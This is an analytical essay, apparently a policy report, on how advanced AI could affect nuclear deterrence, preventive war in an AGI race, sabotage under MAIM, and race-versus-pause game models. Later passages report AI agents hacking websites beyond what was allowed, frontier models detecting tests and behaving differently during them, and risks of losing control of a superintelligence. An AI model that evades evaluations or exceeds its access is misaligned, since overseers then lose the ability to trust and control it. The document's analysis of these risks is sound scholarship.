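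The other difficulty is the amount of computation. Suppose an attacker has 300 sensor reports, and each could come from a real launcher or a decoy. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good algorithms don't check every combination, but for some problems of this kind the work still grows explosively in the worst case. A faster computer helps little, because each extra report can add more work than the extra speed can handle.

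Lin notes that this result covers only the worst case, and that approximate answers often need far less computation. Computers beat every human chess player, for example, even though nobody can solve chess completely. Geist's argument therefore shows that computing power can't guarantee finding submarines, not that AI will fail to find them. But an approximate answer that would be good enough in a tank battle may be useless for a disarming strike.

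### The arithmetic of a first strike

Suppose a country has 200 nuclear targets, counting silos, mobile launchers, bombers and submarines. If an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, its chance of destroying all of them is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent.

| Chance of destroying each target | Average number of survivors | Chance of destroying all 200 |
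|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.95% | 0.1 | 90% |

To raise its chance of total success from 13 to 90 percent, the attacker has to cut its misses from one in 100 to about one in 1,900, and it would still have a one in ten chance of facing retaliation.

Decoys make a disarming strike harder. An attacker might destroy 99 percent of 200 targets by aiming two weapons at each, if each weapon has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target. If the defender adds 200 decoys that the attacker can't distinguish from real targets, the same 400 weapons allow only one shot at each, and about 20 real targets survive.

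A small arsenal gives much less protection. If an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each target and there are only 20, it has an 82 percent chance of destroying them all. AI could therefore endanger North Korea's deterrent well before it endangered China's or Russia's.

Missile defence can make up for some misses. If each of the 200 targets has a single warhead, and the attacker can shoot down 90 percent of the warheads that survive, its chance of escaping unharmed rises from 13 to 82 percent. Much of the technical dispute concerns submarines because, if a single submarine with 80 warheads survives, the chance of stopping all of them is about 0.02 percent.

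The calculation depends heavily on its least realistic assumption, that the targets survive or fail independently. All 200 may get their orders through the same command network, and a failure there, which would affect every weapon at once, matters more than the attacker's accuracy. Suppose a cyberattack has a 50 percent chance of disabling that network, so that no surviving weapon receives an order to fire. With 99 percent accuracy, the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation rises from 13 to 57 percent. Without the cyberattack, raising accuracy to 99.5 percent would halve the misses but increase that chance only to 37 percent. With the cyberattack, even an attacker with 90 percent accuracy, who has practically no chance of destroying every target, has a 50 percent chance of escaping retaliation.

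However, Fearon points out that an attack on the command network would disable it only temporarily. The attacker would have to destroy the surviving weapons, or overthrow the government, before the network recovered. Crews may also be able to act without new orders. British missile submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister says what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government.

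Shared failures can hurt the attacker too. One flaw in its targeting software or one leak of its plan could ruin the strike against every target. If the chance of such a failure is 20 percent, the chance of success can't exceed 80 percent, no matter how accurate the weapons are. Because the attacker can't rehearse the strike, it has no good way to learn whether the chance of a shared failure is 2 percent or 40 percent.

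### The case that AI could break deterrence

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could make it affordable by the mid-2030s. In some conditions, a moving submarine leaves a wake on the surface that radar satellites can detect. Satellites using pulses of light could find even stationary submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them. The same radar satellites could track mobile launchers, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could stop any missiles that survived the strike.

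Pimpale also thinks an attack could come too quickly for launch on warning, in which a country fires its missiles after detecting an attack but before it lands. A missile on a low, flat path from a submarine could cover 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes. He thinks AI is unlikely to be able to hack the warning systems outright, but it might confuse them or make commanders doubt them. More precise missiles would also allow much smaller warheads. By his estimate, a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would weaken the moral taboo against it.

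*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes less exotic versions of the same threat. Drones could watch mobile launchers, and seabed sensors could detect submarines passing through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. Even if this tracking only partly worked, a country might doubt that its forces would survive an attack, and so be tempted to fire first in a crisis.

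Pimpale's case depends on costs. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender can build missiles more cheaply than the attacker can stop them. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the attacker would have the advantage. But that is a hundredfold cut, and he predicts a cut of about tenfold, which would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

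Even tenfold savings look optimistic on Pimpale's own figures. Research and overheads make up about 50 to 70 percent of spending at the two rocket companies he examines. If AI made both free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, production costs would also have to fall by 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale replies that production also includes a lot of office work and overpriced components. For example, an instrument that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Large savings are therefore plausible, but perhaps not large enough for the strike he describes.

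The defender could also see much of this coming, because nobody can launch tens of thousands of interceptors in secret. A rival six to 12 months behind in AI would soon have similar tools for hiding its forces. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* suggests that underwater drones could imitate the signature of a missile submarine, and that AI could insert false images into a satellite feed. Russia and Ukraine already use large numbers of decoys that copy the look, heat and radar signature of real equipment. Pimpale's scenario therefore requires a lead of several years, during which the rival neither catches up nor finds a cheap countermeasure.

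Rendall and colleagues object to the whole method, because people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon asks how anyone can define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine, and still not be improbable.

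This is a good reason not to treat Fearon's conclusion as certain, and he concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. But the gorilla comparison can't be used to estimate how likely such powers are, and it isn't a reason to race. Fearon argues that if superintelligence had such powers, nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. Rendall and colleagues think the question would then be whether humans remained in control at all.

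These arguments rest on physics, computing and military history, since no government has attempted a disarming strike with advanced AI. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that by 2025 it would be possible to find and target anything that moved on the surface of the earth, but launchers can still hide. On present evidence, neither the United States nor China could use a lead of months to disarm the other. A lead of several years might be enough to disarm a small nuclear power, or a large one that failed to respond.

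### What deterrence leaves open

Nuclear weapons protect a country's survival much better than its other interests, so they leave room for a great deal of coercion. Fearon expects that AI could help a state seize territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or territory that a nuclear power doesn't consider vital. He gives the example of China using AI-assisted targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Cyberattacks and propaganda can also do serious harm without giving the victim a believable reason to launch nuclear missiles.

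Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups. AI could help them make biological or chemical weapons, and a threat to destroy cities would do little to deter a group that has no cities or can't be identified. He thinks the United States and China share an interest in preventing this, much as the United States and the Soviet Union shared an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. AI-assisted biology would be harder to police, because the same research also leads to medicines.

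Deterrence can also fail through a mistake, and automation could make mistakes more likely. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An officer who had learned to trust a usually reliable AI might not have questioned the warning. Horowitz adds that developers would have to train such an AI on simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones.

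Horowitz expects states to take more risks with automation when they have less confidence in their second strike. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that by most accounts could pass launch authority to local commanders if an attack cut off the leadership. Russia reportedly still has it. In 2022 North Korea declared that if an attack endangered its command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". An American lead in AI could therefore make accidental war more likely by frightening weaker nuclear powers, even if Washington never considered a first strike.

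The United States and China made a start on this problem in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) notes that France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already made a similar joint declaration. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* dismisses the Lima statement as "low-hanging fruit", since leaders are unlikely to want to give up that decision.

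Besides being easy to make, the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. America's 2022 nuclear policy was broader. In it, America promised human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision, according to SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute. A president could comply fully with the Lima statement while relying on an AI to determine whether missiles were coming and which responses were available.

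Commitments that go beyond launch decisions have met resistance. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of entire nuclear command systems, including any that use AI. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* gives the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. The United States, the United Kingdom and France had already promised human control over launch decisions, so they may have opposed the resolution because it also covered the rest of the command system. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), the Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026.

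New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) says that nuclear powers still have no agreed definition of human control and have held no sustained talks on putting it into practice. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recommends self-imposed limits, partly because agreements on AI are hard to verify. Kimball wants a binding commitment to human control and an end to plans for immediate retaliation. Leaders who can wait to confirm an attack have less reason to leave the judgement to a machine, but they will wait only if they trust their forces to survive.

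## The danger of attack while power is shifting

If nuclear forces can survive advanced AI, neither the United States nor China could safely conquer the other, whoever won the race. But a state that expects to lose may not want to rely on that. It might attack its rival's AI programme early, while the two are still close to equal. A state launches this kind of preventive attack to stop its rival from becoming stronger, so it can happen even if the rival has threatened nobody.

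### The commitment problem

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states should in principle be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why they sometimes fail to. One reason is that each state knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and has an incentive to bluff about them. Another is the commitment problem. A rising state may sincerely offer generous terms today, but it will be able to demand more once it is stronger, and no higher authority can hold it to its promise. A declining state that foresees this may prefer to fight now, even if it would have accepted the original terms had they been permanent.

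Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traced the danger to large, rapid shifts in power. The rising state can try to compensate the declining state for future losses with concessions now, but it can't give away more than it has. If the declining state stands to lose more than that, no offer will satisfy it.

A race to AGI could produce a shift of this kind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that states that believe AGI brings a decisive strategic advantage have an incentive to go to war to keep adversaries from getting it. They find this particularly plausible if the adversary can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate them.

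### A worked model

Suppose two states divide a good, such as territory or influence, that is worth 1 in each period. The declining state has a chance p₁ of winning a war now and a smaller chance p₂ from the next period on. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole good from then on, but the war lowers the declining state's payoff by c in every period. The discount factor d measures how much the declining state values the future. If d is 0.9, a benefit one period from now is worth 90 percent as much to it as the same benefit today.

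If the declining state fights now, it can expect p₁ − c in every period, which is worth (p₁ − c)/(1 − d) today. If it waits, the most its rival can concede is the whole good for one period. After that, the rival has to offer only enough to keep it from fighting, which is p₂ − c, or nothing if p₂ is smaller than c. War now therefore pays if

(p₁ − c)/(1 − d) > 1 + d × max(0, p₂ − c)/(1 − d).

Suppose a state has an even chance of winning a war now (p₁ = 0.5), a discount factor of 0.9 and a war cost of 0.2. Fighting now is worth 3. If its chance of winning later is 45 percent, waiting is worth 3.25, so it keeps the peace. If that chance is 40 percent, waiting is worth 2.8, so it attacks. Fighting and waiting are worth the same at about 42 percent, so a drop of about eight percentage points is enough to cause a war.

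| Cost of war per period (c) | War now pays if p₂ falls below |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 or more | No fall is enough |

Raising the cost of war from 0.1 to 0.3 barely changes the tipping point. A higher cost makes fighting now less attractive, but it also weakens the declining state's threat to fight later, so its rival can offer it less. At 0.4, war no longer happens, because fighting is worth only 1, which the rival can match by conceding the whole good for one period.

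The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. With a war cost of 0.2, a fall from 50 to 40 percent in one period leads to war. If the same fall is spread over five periods, two points at a time, the rival can offset each step with concessions and both sides keep the peace.

So far, the worst outcome for a state that gives in without a fight has been getting nothing. The loser of an AI race might expect something worse, such as foreign rule or the destruction of its government. Suppose its leaders value that outcome at −0.5 a period. If power shifts far enough, they would fight if war cost them less than 0.85, compared with 0.4 before. The limit is only 0.6 if losing the war would bring the same outcome, because attacking would then risk what they want to avoid.

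A nuclear war might do damage of 2 a period, twice the value of everything in dispute. Leaders with an even chance of winning would expect −1.5 a period from such a war. They would start it only if they valued submission at less than about −1.8, which means they would have to consider submission worse than nuclear war.

The model leaves out a lot by assuming that war settles the dispute permanently, that both sides know the odds, and that leaders calculate coldly. It still distinguishes two situations that are easy to confuse. A state that expects only to lose influence has little reason to risk a nuclear war, while one that expects to lose its independence might take the risk.

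### What an attack on an AI programme would involve

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller writes that a preventive attacker could target laboratories, chip factories, data centres or the power stations that supply them, corrupt the models, or threaten or kill researchers and investors. The means range from missile strikes and cyberattacks to sabotage and psychological warfare, and most are familiar from past efforts to stop nuclear programmes.

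Those efforts offer some evidence about when states attack. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials considered it in 1969, when China already had the bomb. Neither government went ahead. These few cases suggest that leaders are much more cautious when the target is a great power or can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

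Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, compared three scenarios for a preventive war over AGI and judged the probability low in absolute terms. Their final report for RAND, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, it examines four variables, which correspond closely to parts of the model:

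- the size and speed of the expected shift in power (the gap between p₁ and p₂)
- how well a preventive attack would work (p₁)
- what it would cost (c)
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, or expect it to make excessive demands once it is stronger (what the declining state gets if it waits)

Attacking a nuclear power is dangerous for the attacker. According to the report, as quoted by Clark, leaders would have to believe before attacking that they could stop the rival "while avoiding escalation to a general war that could guarantee the same fate". They would also have to expect AGI to bring a decisive and irreversible shift in power. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

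Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. One likely reason is that a state with AGI can see what it does and may be able to use it in the attack, while a state without AGI has to guess what it does and attack with weaker tools. The greater danger may therefore come from the leader, currently the United States. This fits the objection to the democratic-lead strategy that a leader could make its victory permanent only by stopping its rival.

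*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) shows how the argument for racing undermines itself. Americans who want to race usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both are true, China has strong reasons to attack an American project that is close to success. Supporters of the race could reply that Chinese leaders don't believe superintelligence would be decisive. In that case an attack would be less likely, but the American lead would also do little to make them accept a deal.

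Rendall and colleagues see further reasons to doubt that either government would attack. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and tend to dismiss it as science fiction. Bombing a rival's data centres might not end its programme, and a government seems unlikely to risk nuclear war over activity that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also worry that a race could make a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories more likely to lead to war, even if nobody had planned an attack on AI.

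A deliberate war over AI therefore looks unlikely for now, in large part because nuclear weapons deter it. Covert sabotage looks more likely, because it costs far less and may never lead to open conflict.

### Three ways to avert an attack

To denial and punishment, Mueller adds a third way to discourage a preventive attack, which is reassurance.

A government that relies on denial could hide or harden its data centres, defend them against missiles and hackers, and spread the work over enough sites that losing one wouldn't stop it. Most of these measures threaten nobody else. But the government has to pay for them in advance, they slow its AI work, and an attacker can target whichever weak point remains.

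Denial also works poorly if an attacker loses little by trying, as Mueller points out. Suppose successful sabotage would delay the shift in power by one period, and the delay is worth 0.4 to the saboteur. With a 5 percent chance of success, the attempt is worth 0.02. No government would fight a war for that, but one might approve a cyberattack if it expected to lose only 0.01 by trying. To deter the cyberattack, the defender would have to make failure damaging to the attacker as well as likely.

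The threat of punishment by nuclear weapons and strong conventional forces probably deters a large missile strike on either country's data centres. It does less to deter a small or deniable attack, since few people would believe a threat to answer a damaged training run with nuclear weapons. Threatening to retaliate in kind may not deter such an attack either. Mueller cites a 2025 commentary he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr, in which they observe that a state losing the race might gladly give up part of its own AI programme if it could destroy a more valuable part of its rival's.

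Reassurance makes peace more attractive than an attack. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, whose leaders lacked such reassurance and started a disastrous war partly because they thought their position would only get worse. To reassure China, the United States could share some technology with Chinese firms, open parts of its AI work to inspection, or even deliberately leave its data centres vulnerable. But rivals usually trust actions more than words, and Mueller thinks reassurance is more promising with other countries than with China, at least in the near term.

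Some of these measures conflict. A government can't both protect its data centres as fully as possible to deter an attack and leave them vulnerable enough to reassure its rival. Sharing technology with China may reduce its fear but also improve its ability to attack. Mueller therefore favours steps that help with one aim without hurting the others, such as getting better at identifying who carried out a covert attack.

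The model also shows how much can depend on leaders' beliefs, which Mueller thinks matter more for stability than the facts about AGI. Suppose a war costs 0.2, and leaders see a 20 percent chance that a rival's AI will leave them with no hope of winning later and an 80 percent chance that nothing will change. Waiting is worth about 3.2 to them and fighting is worth 3, so they keep the peace. If they raise their estimate to 30 percent, waiting is worth only about 2.9 and they attack, even if the rival's AI is no better than in the first case.

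For this reason, Mueller advises a country that is ahead not to oversell what AGI could do for its military. He admits the US government has little control over this, because AI companies and many others have strong incentives to promise investors spectacular results. He also notes that China's leaders may not want to stop American progress. They may prefer to steal the results, or doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by an American company.

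### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope to turn the danger of preventive attack into a source of stability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. A state that tries to build superintelligence threatens its rivals because it could use the system to dominate them or lose control of it. The rivals have reason to stop the project early, so a government that knows this should be deterred from starting it.

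The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, but a nuclear power can wait until after an attack to retaliate. Under MAIM, the rival has to act before the project succeeds. It has to detect the project, decide that the project has crossed a threshold, sabotage it effectively, and keep the conflict from escalating.

Detection is the easiest of these. Frontier AI requires huge data centres and a lot of electricity, and thousands of people know something about the work. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), expects China to monitor American AI closely and doubts that American security is good enough to prevent it. But knowing where the computers are doesn't reveal what they are doing. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, points out that the same chips can serve many purposes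 and that better algorithms get more out of each chip. Chinese leaders could also misjudge a project they are watching. According to IAPS, influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence.

The threshold is harder to define because AI improves in many small steps, none as easy to recognise as a missile launch. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney make this one of their objections to MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is more sympathetic to MAIM, but he also argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that it needs changes, including a clearer threshold, before it meets the conditions for deterrence.

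Events since then support them. AI that designs its own successors is an obvious candidate for the threshold because it could quickly produce a decisive lead. By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought the early stages of this were arguably under way, given how much AI engineers rely on AI coding agents. No one knows exactly when it began, and no government is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's project over it, though covert sabotage may have gone unreported. If AI's share of the work rises from a tenth to a half to nearly all of it, each increase looks much like the last, so a rival that waits for a clear signal may wait too long.

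Sabotage might begin with covert cyberattacks and end with missiles aimed at data centres. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. A developer can restore a damaged training run from a backup or move it to another site, so the saboteur may gain only weeks or months and have to attack again. The developer will improve its defences after each attack and may become more secretive, as Iraq did when it moved its nuclear work underground after 1981.

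To limit escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments make clear in advance how they would move from mild to severe sabotage, be more open about their AI projects, and build large data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. These measures would make a conflict less terrible, but they would also make an attack more tempting because its consequences would be less severe. Mueller mentions the opposite tactic of placing valuable targets near civilians to deter an attack by making escalation look more likely. A government that believed in its AI programme would have little reason to make it easier to destroy.

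In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics of MAIM by arguing that large AI projects are difficult to hide from spies, and that nuclear deterrence has also had to work without perfectly clear red lines. The argument about spies is fairly strong, at least while frontier AI needs enormous data centres. The comparison with nuclear red lines is weaker. A nuclear power can tolerate some ambiguity because it can still retaliate after its enemy has crossed the line. Under MAIM, a state that reacts too late may have lost its chance to respond, so it has a reason to act early and on poor evidence.

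The critics are right that MAIM is not yet a stable form of deterrence. But the incentive it describes is real, and a government planning a secret sprint to superintelligence should expect its rivals to try to stop it. Expecting sabotage may make some leaders careful, but it can also lead them to hide their work and hurry.

Other researchers prefer to reduce the reasons for an attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war in favour of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience. They want the United States to strengthen its AI industry against attack and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, without aiming either to win the race or to slow it down.

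Resilience has a practical advantage over MAIM because a government can pursue it alone, without agreeing on a threshold with its rival. It also reduces the fear of falling behind, since a country that can withstand a rival's new AI weapons has less reason to prevent their development. But hardening the leader's data centres before the rival feels secure is risky. If Chinese planners thought they could sabotage an American project this year but not next year, they might act now. Reassurance would have to come early enough to prevent this.

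### Whether a faster race would be safer

Slowing the shift in power could prolong the danger. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the most dangerous time is the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives. States don't know how close their rivals are or what they intend, so they assume the worst. Kreps compares this with the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty helped produce crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quicker move to AGI would shorten the period, provided that governments could follow each other's progress.

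Kreps also expects AGI itself to help keep the peace. She imagines governments and companies running separate AI simulations of a crisis, with shared methods for testing them. Before ordering a blockade, for example, a president could see how it might affect both economies and how the other side might respond. If the simulations in Washington and Beijing produced similar results, the two governments would be less likely to misread each other.

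Brundage, in another chapter, thinks speed is itself the problem, because companies and countries in a close race will cut corners on safety. He notes that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so. Outside experts, he adds, often got only days or weeks to test a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated weapons and warning systems react to each other before people understand what is happening. The analogy is to the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading helped send American share prices plunging within minutes.

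AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* rates the risk of machines launching nuclear weapons lower, because it expects that no government will give them that power. But it agrees that AI makes humans more likely to start a war, through arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines.

Kreps and Brundage address partly different causes of war. Removing uncertainty, as Kreps proposes, helps if states fight because they misjudge each other, but it does much less for the commitment problem, in which both sides may understand the situation perfectly. In the worked model, the declining state attacks because it knows exactly how fast it will lose power. A faster decline is more dangerous, since the same loss of power causes a war if it happens at once but not if it is spread over several periods.

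RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* says that uncertainty about AGI might increase the pressure for preventive action, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while the danger is unclear. If a rival openly demonstrated an AI that could soon win a war, leaders would lose that reason to wait.

Kreps's argument also assumes that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which from 2025 means between 2040 and 2055. Many experts now expect it sooner. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, although it says researchers know less about how much this would speed up AI as a whole. Brundage's dates, by contrast, look too early. He expected AI to be superhuman at nearly all of coding and mathematics by the end of 2025, which was premature. His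 main forecast is that AI will do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027.

Kreps wants the dangerous period to be short, so an early AGI would not by itself refute her, but her solution needs time. Governments would have to develop their simulations, agree on how to test them and learn when not to trust them. That would probably take more than five years, though fifteen might be enough. Mueller expects armies and economies to need more than a few years to absorb AGI, so the uncertainty might also outlast its arrival.

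She also assumed moderate transparency, meaning that rivals can follow each other's progress through published test results, computing power in use and disclosures about models. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. A foreign government can learn a good deal from public sources. American companies publish long safety reports on major models, and anyone can download and test China's open-weight ones. After the attack on Hugging Face, both OpenAI and the independent evaluator METR published investigations.

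Much of it is hard to interpret, however. Rendall and colleagues describe measurements of AI capability as imprecise and often wrong. They add that frontier models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them, so a published result may not show what a model would do in use. Computing power is also hard to attribute when Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in other countries. The public sees mostly commercial models, which reveal little about what either military can do with AI.

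The Hugging Face attack supports Brundage's warning that developers don't have full control of their systems, although it doesn't show that the race caused the failure. The flash war and preventive attack he fears haven't happened yet. Even so, his argument is currently stronger than Kreps's, because progress has been faster than she expected and the transparency she relied on is only partly in place.

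More transparency would still help, and it could begin before AGI. It would help most if it showed rivals a project's limits as well as its capabilities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use illustrative scores to describe how supporters of racing see the contest. If both states hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. On these scores, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does.

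But a state gets the payoff of 4 for racing alone only if its rival does nothing while losing. If the risk of attack lowers that payoff by more than 1, a state does better to hold back as long as its rival does too. It would still race if it expected its rival to race, so each government would need convincing evidence that the other was holding back.

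## Restraint between rivals who keep competing

Loss of control over a superintelligent AI would harm both the winner and the loser of the race, whereas in most contests between states one side's loss is the other's gain. If an American system spread through the world's computers and nobody could stop it, Chinese hospitals and power stations would be in as much danger as American ones. Each government therefore has a selfish reason to want the other to be careful, even if they distrust each other and go on competing.

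Events in 2026 made this danger easier to take seriously. One was the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks what would happen if such agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the breach was not deliberate. An accident could therefore start a conflict long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

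Those agents were far less capable than a superintelligence, so the incidents are only indirect evidence about whether people could control one. Some people who build AI doubt that people could. Alexandr Wang, who helped propose MAIM and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November about the risk of losing control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as saying he finds it "hard to imagine" that humanity could control a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people.

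Rivals may be careless even when they share a danger, because a state that skips precautions gets the whole benefit of winning while its rival bears part of the risk. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. In the model, more teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more to winning than skill does.

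Information can also increase the danger, because a team that knows a rival is just ahead also knows that dropping a few precautions might be enough to win.

### When a pause serves each state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful result, partly by changing one assumption. In the 2016 model, a disaster was no worse for a team than total defeat by a bitter enemy. Roussel and colleagues allow it to be much worse. They also give each state a simple choice between racing and pausing, which it makes once. Four quantities determine what it should do:

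- the capability gap, or how far the leader is ahead
- the winner's advantage (W), which is 0 if the loser benefits as much as the winner and 1 if the winner takes everything
- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence (C), on a scale where a safe win is worth 1
- uncertainty (σ), which determines how reliably the stronger state wins

If a state races and wins, there is a 15 percent chance that its superintelligence causes a catastrophe for everyone, but there is no such risk if it pauses and wins. A pause is a temporary halt to make the technology safe, after which one of the two states still builds it.

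A state's expected payoff is

p[s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − p)[s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C],

where p is its chance of winning, s is the chance that its own system would be safe, and s′ is the same chance for its rival's system. Both s and s′ are 1 after a pause and 0.85 after a race.

Suppose two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1). If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 82 percent. When C = 1, racing alone is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.57, more than the 0.50 each state gets if both pause. The table gives the payoffs for three values of C.

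| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Pause while rival races | Both race | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | "Preemption": both race |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | "Trust": each copies what it expects the other to do |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | "Safe Harmony": both pause |

At a cost of 1, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. At a cost of 3, each state should do what it expects its rival to do. At a cost of 10, pausing is slightly better even if the rival races.

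The fourth outcome, "Subversion", requires a clear leader. Suppose the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states race or both pause, and C is 3. If the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its own chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing. This raises its payoff from 0.12 to 0.15, after accounting for the risk of catastrophe. The leader still does better to pause, because its payoff against a racing laggard is 0.45 if it pauses and 0.30 if it races.

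The cost of a catastrophe, C, is easier to judge as the risk a government would take to win. In a winner-takes-all contest, a government with a C of 3 would accept up to a 25 percent chance of catastrophe to turn certain defeat into victory. In the model, evenly matched states race if they would accept more than about a 39 percent chance and pause if they would accept less than about 10 percent. In between, they pause only if each trusts the other to pause. Hendrycks and colleagues feared that officials would tolerate a double-digit risk, but by this rule many such officials could still agree to pause if they could check on each other.

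Sharing the benefits of AI would also help. If the loser of a safe contest still got 30 percent of what the winner gets, evenly matched states would need a C of 0.8 instead of 1.6 to make a mutual pause possible. Doubling the uncertainty, σ, has a similar effect. This σ measures how much luck affects which state wins. Roussel and colleagues interpret it as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their equations one of the two states always succeeds.

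### What the model leaves out

The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. The calculations in the appendix are correct, but the result depends on several assumptions.

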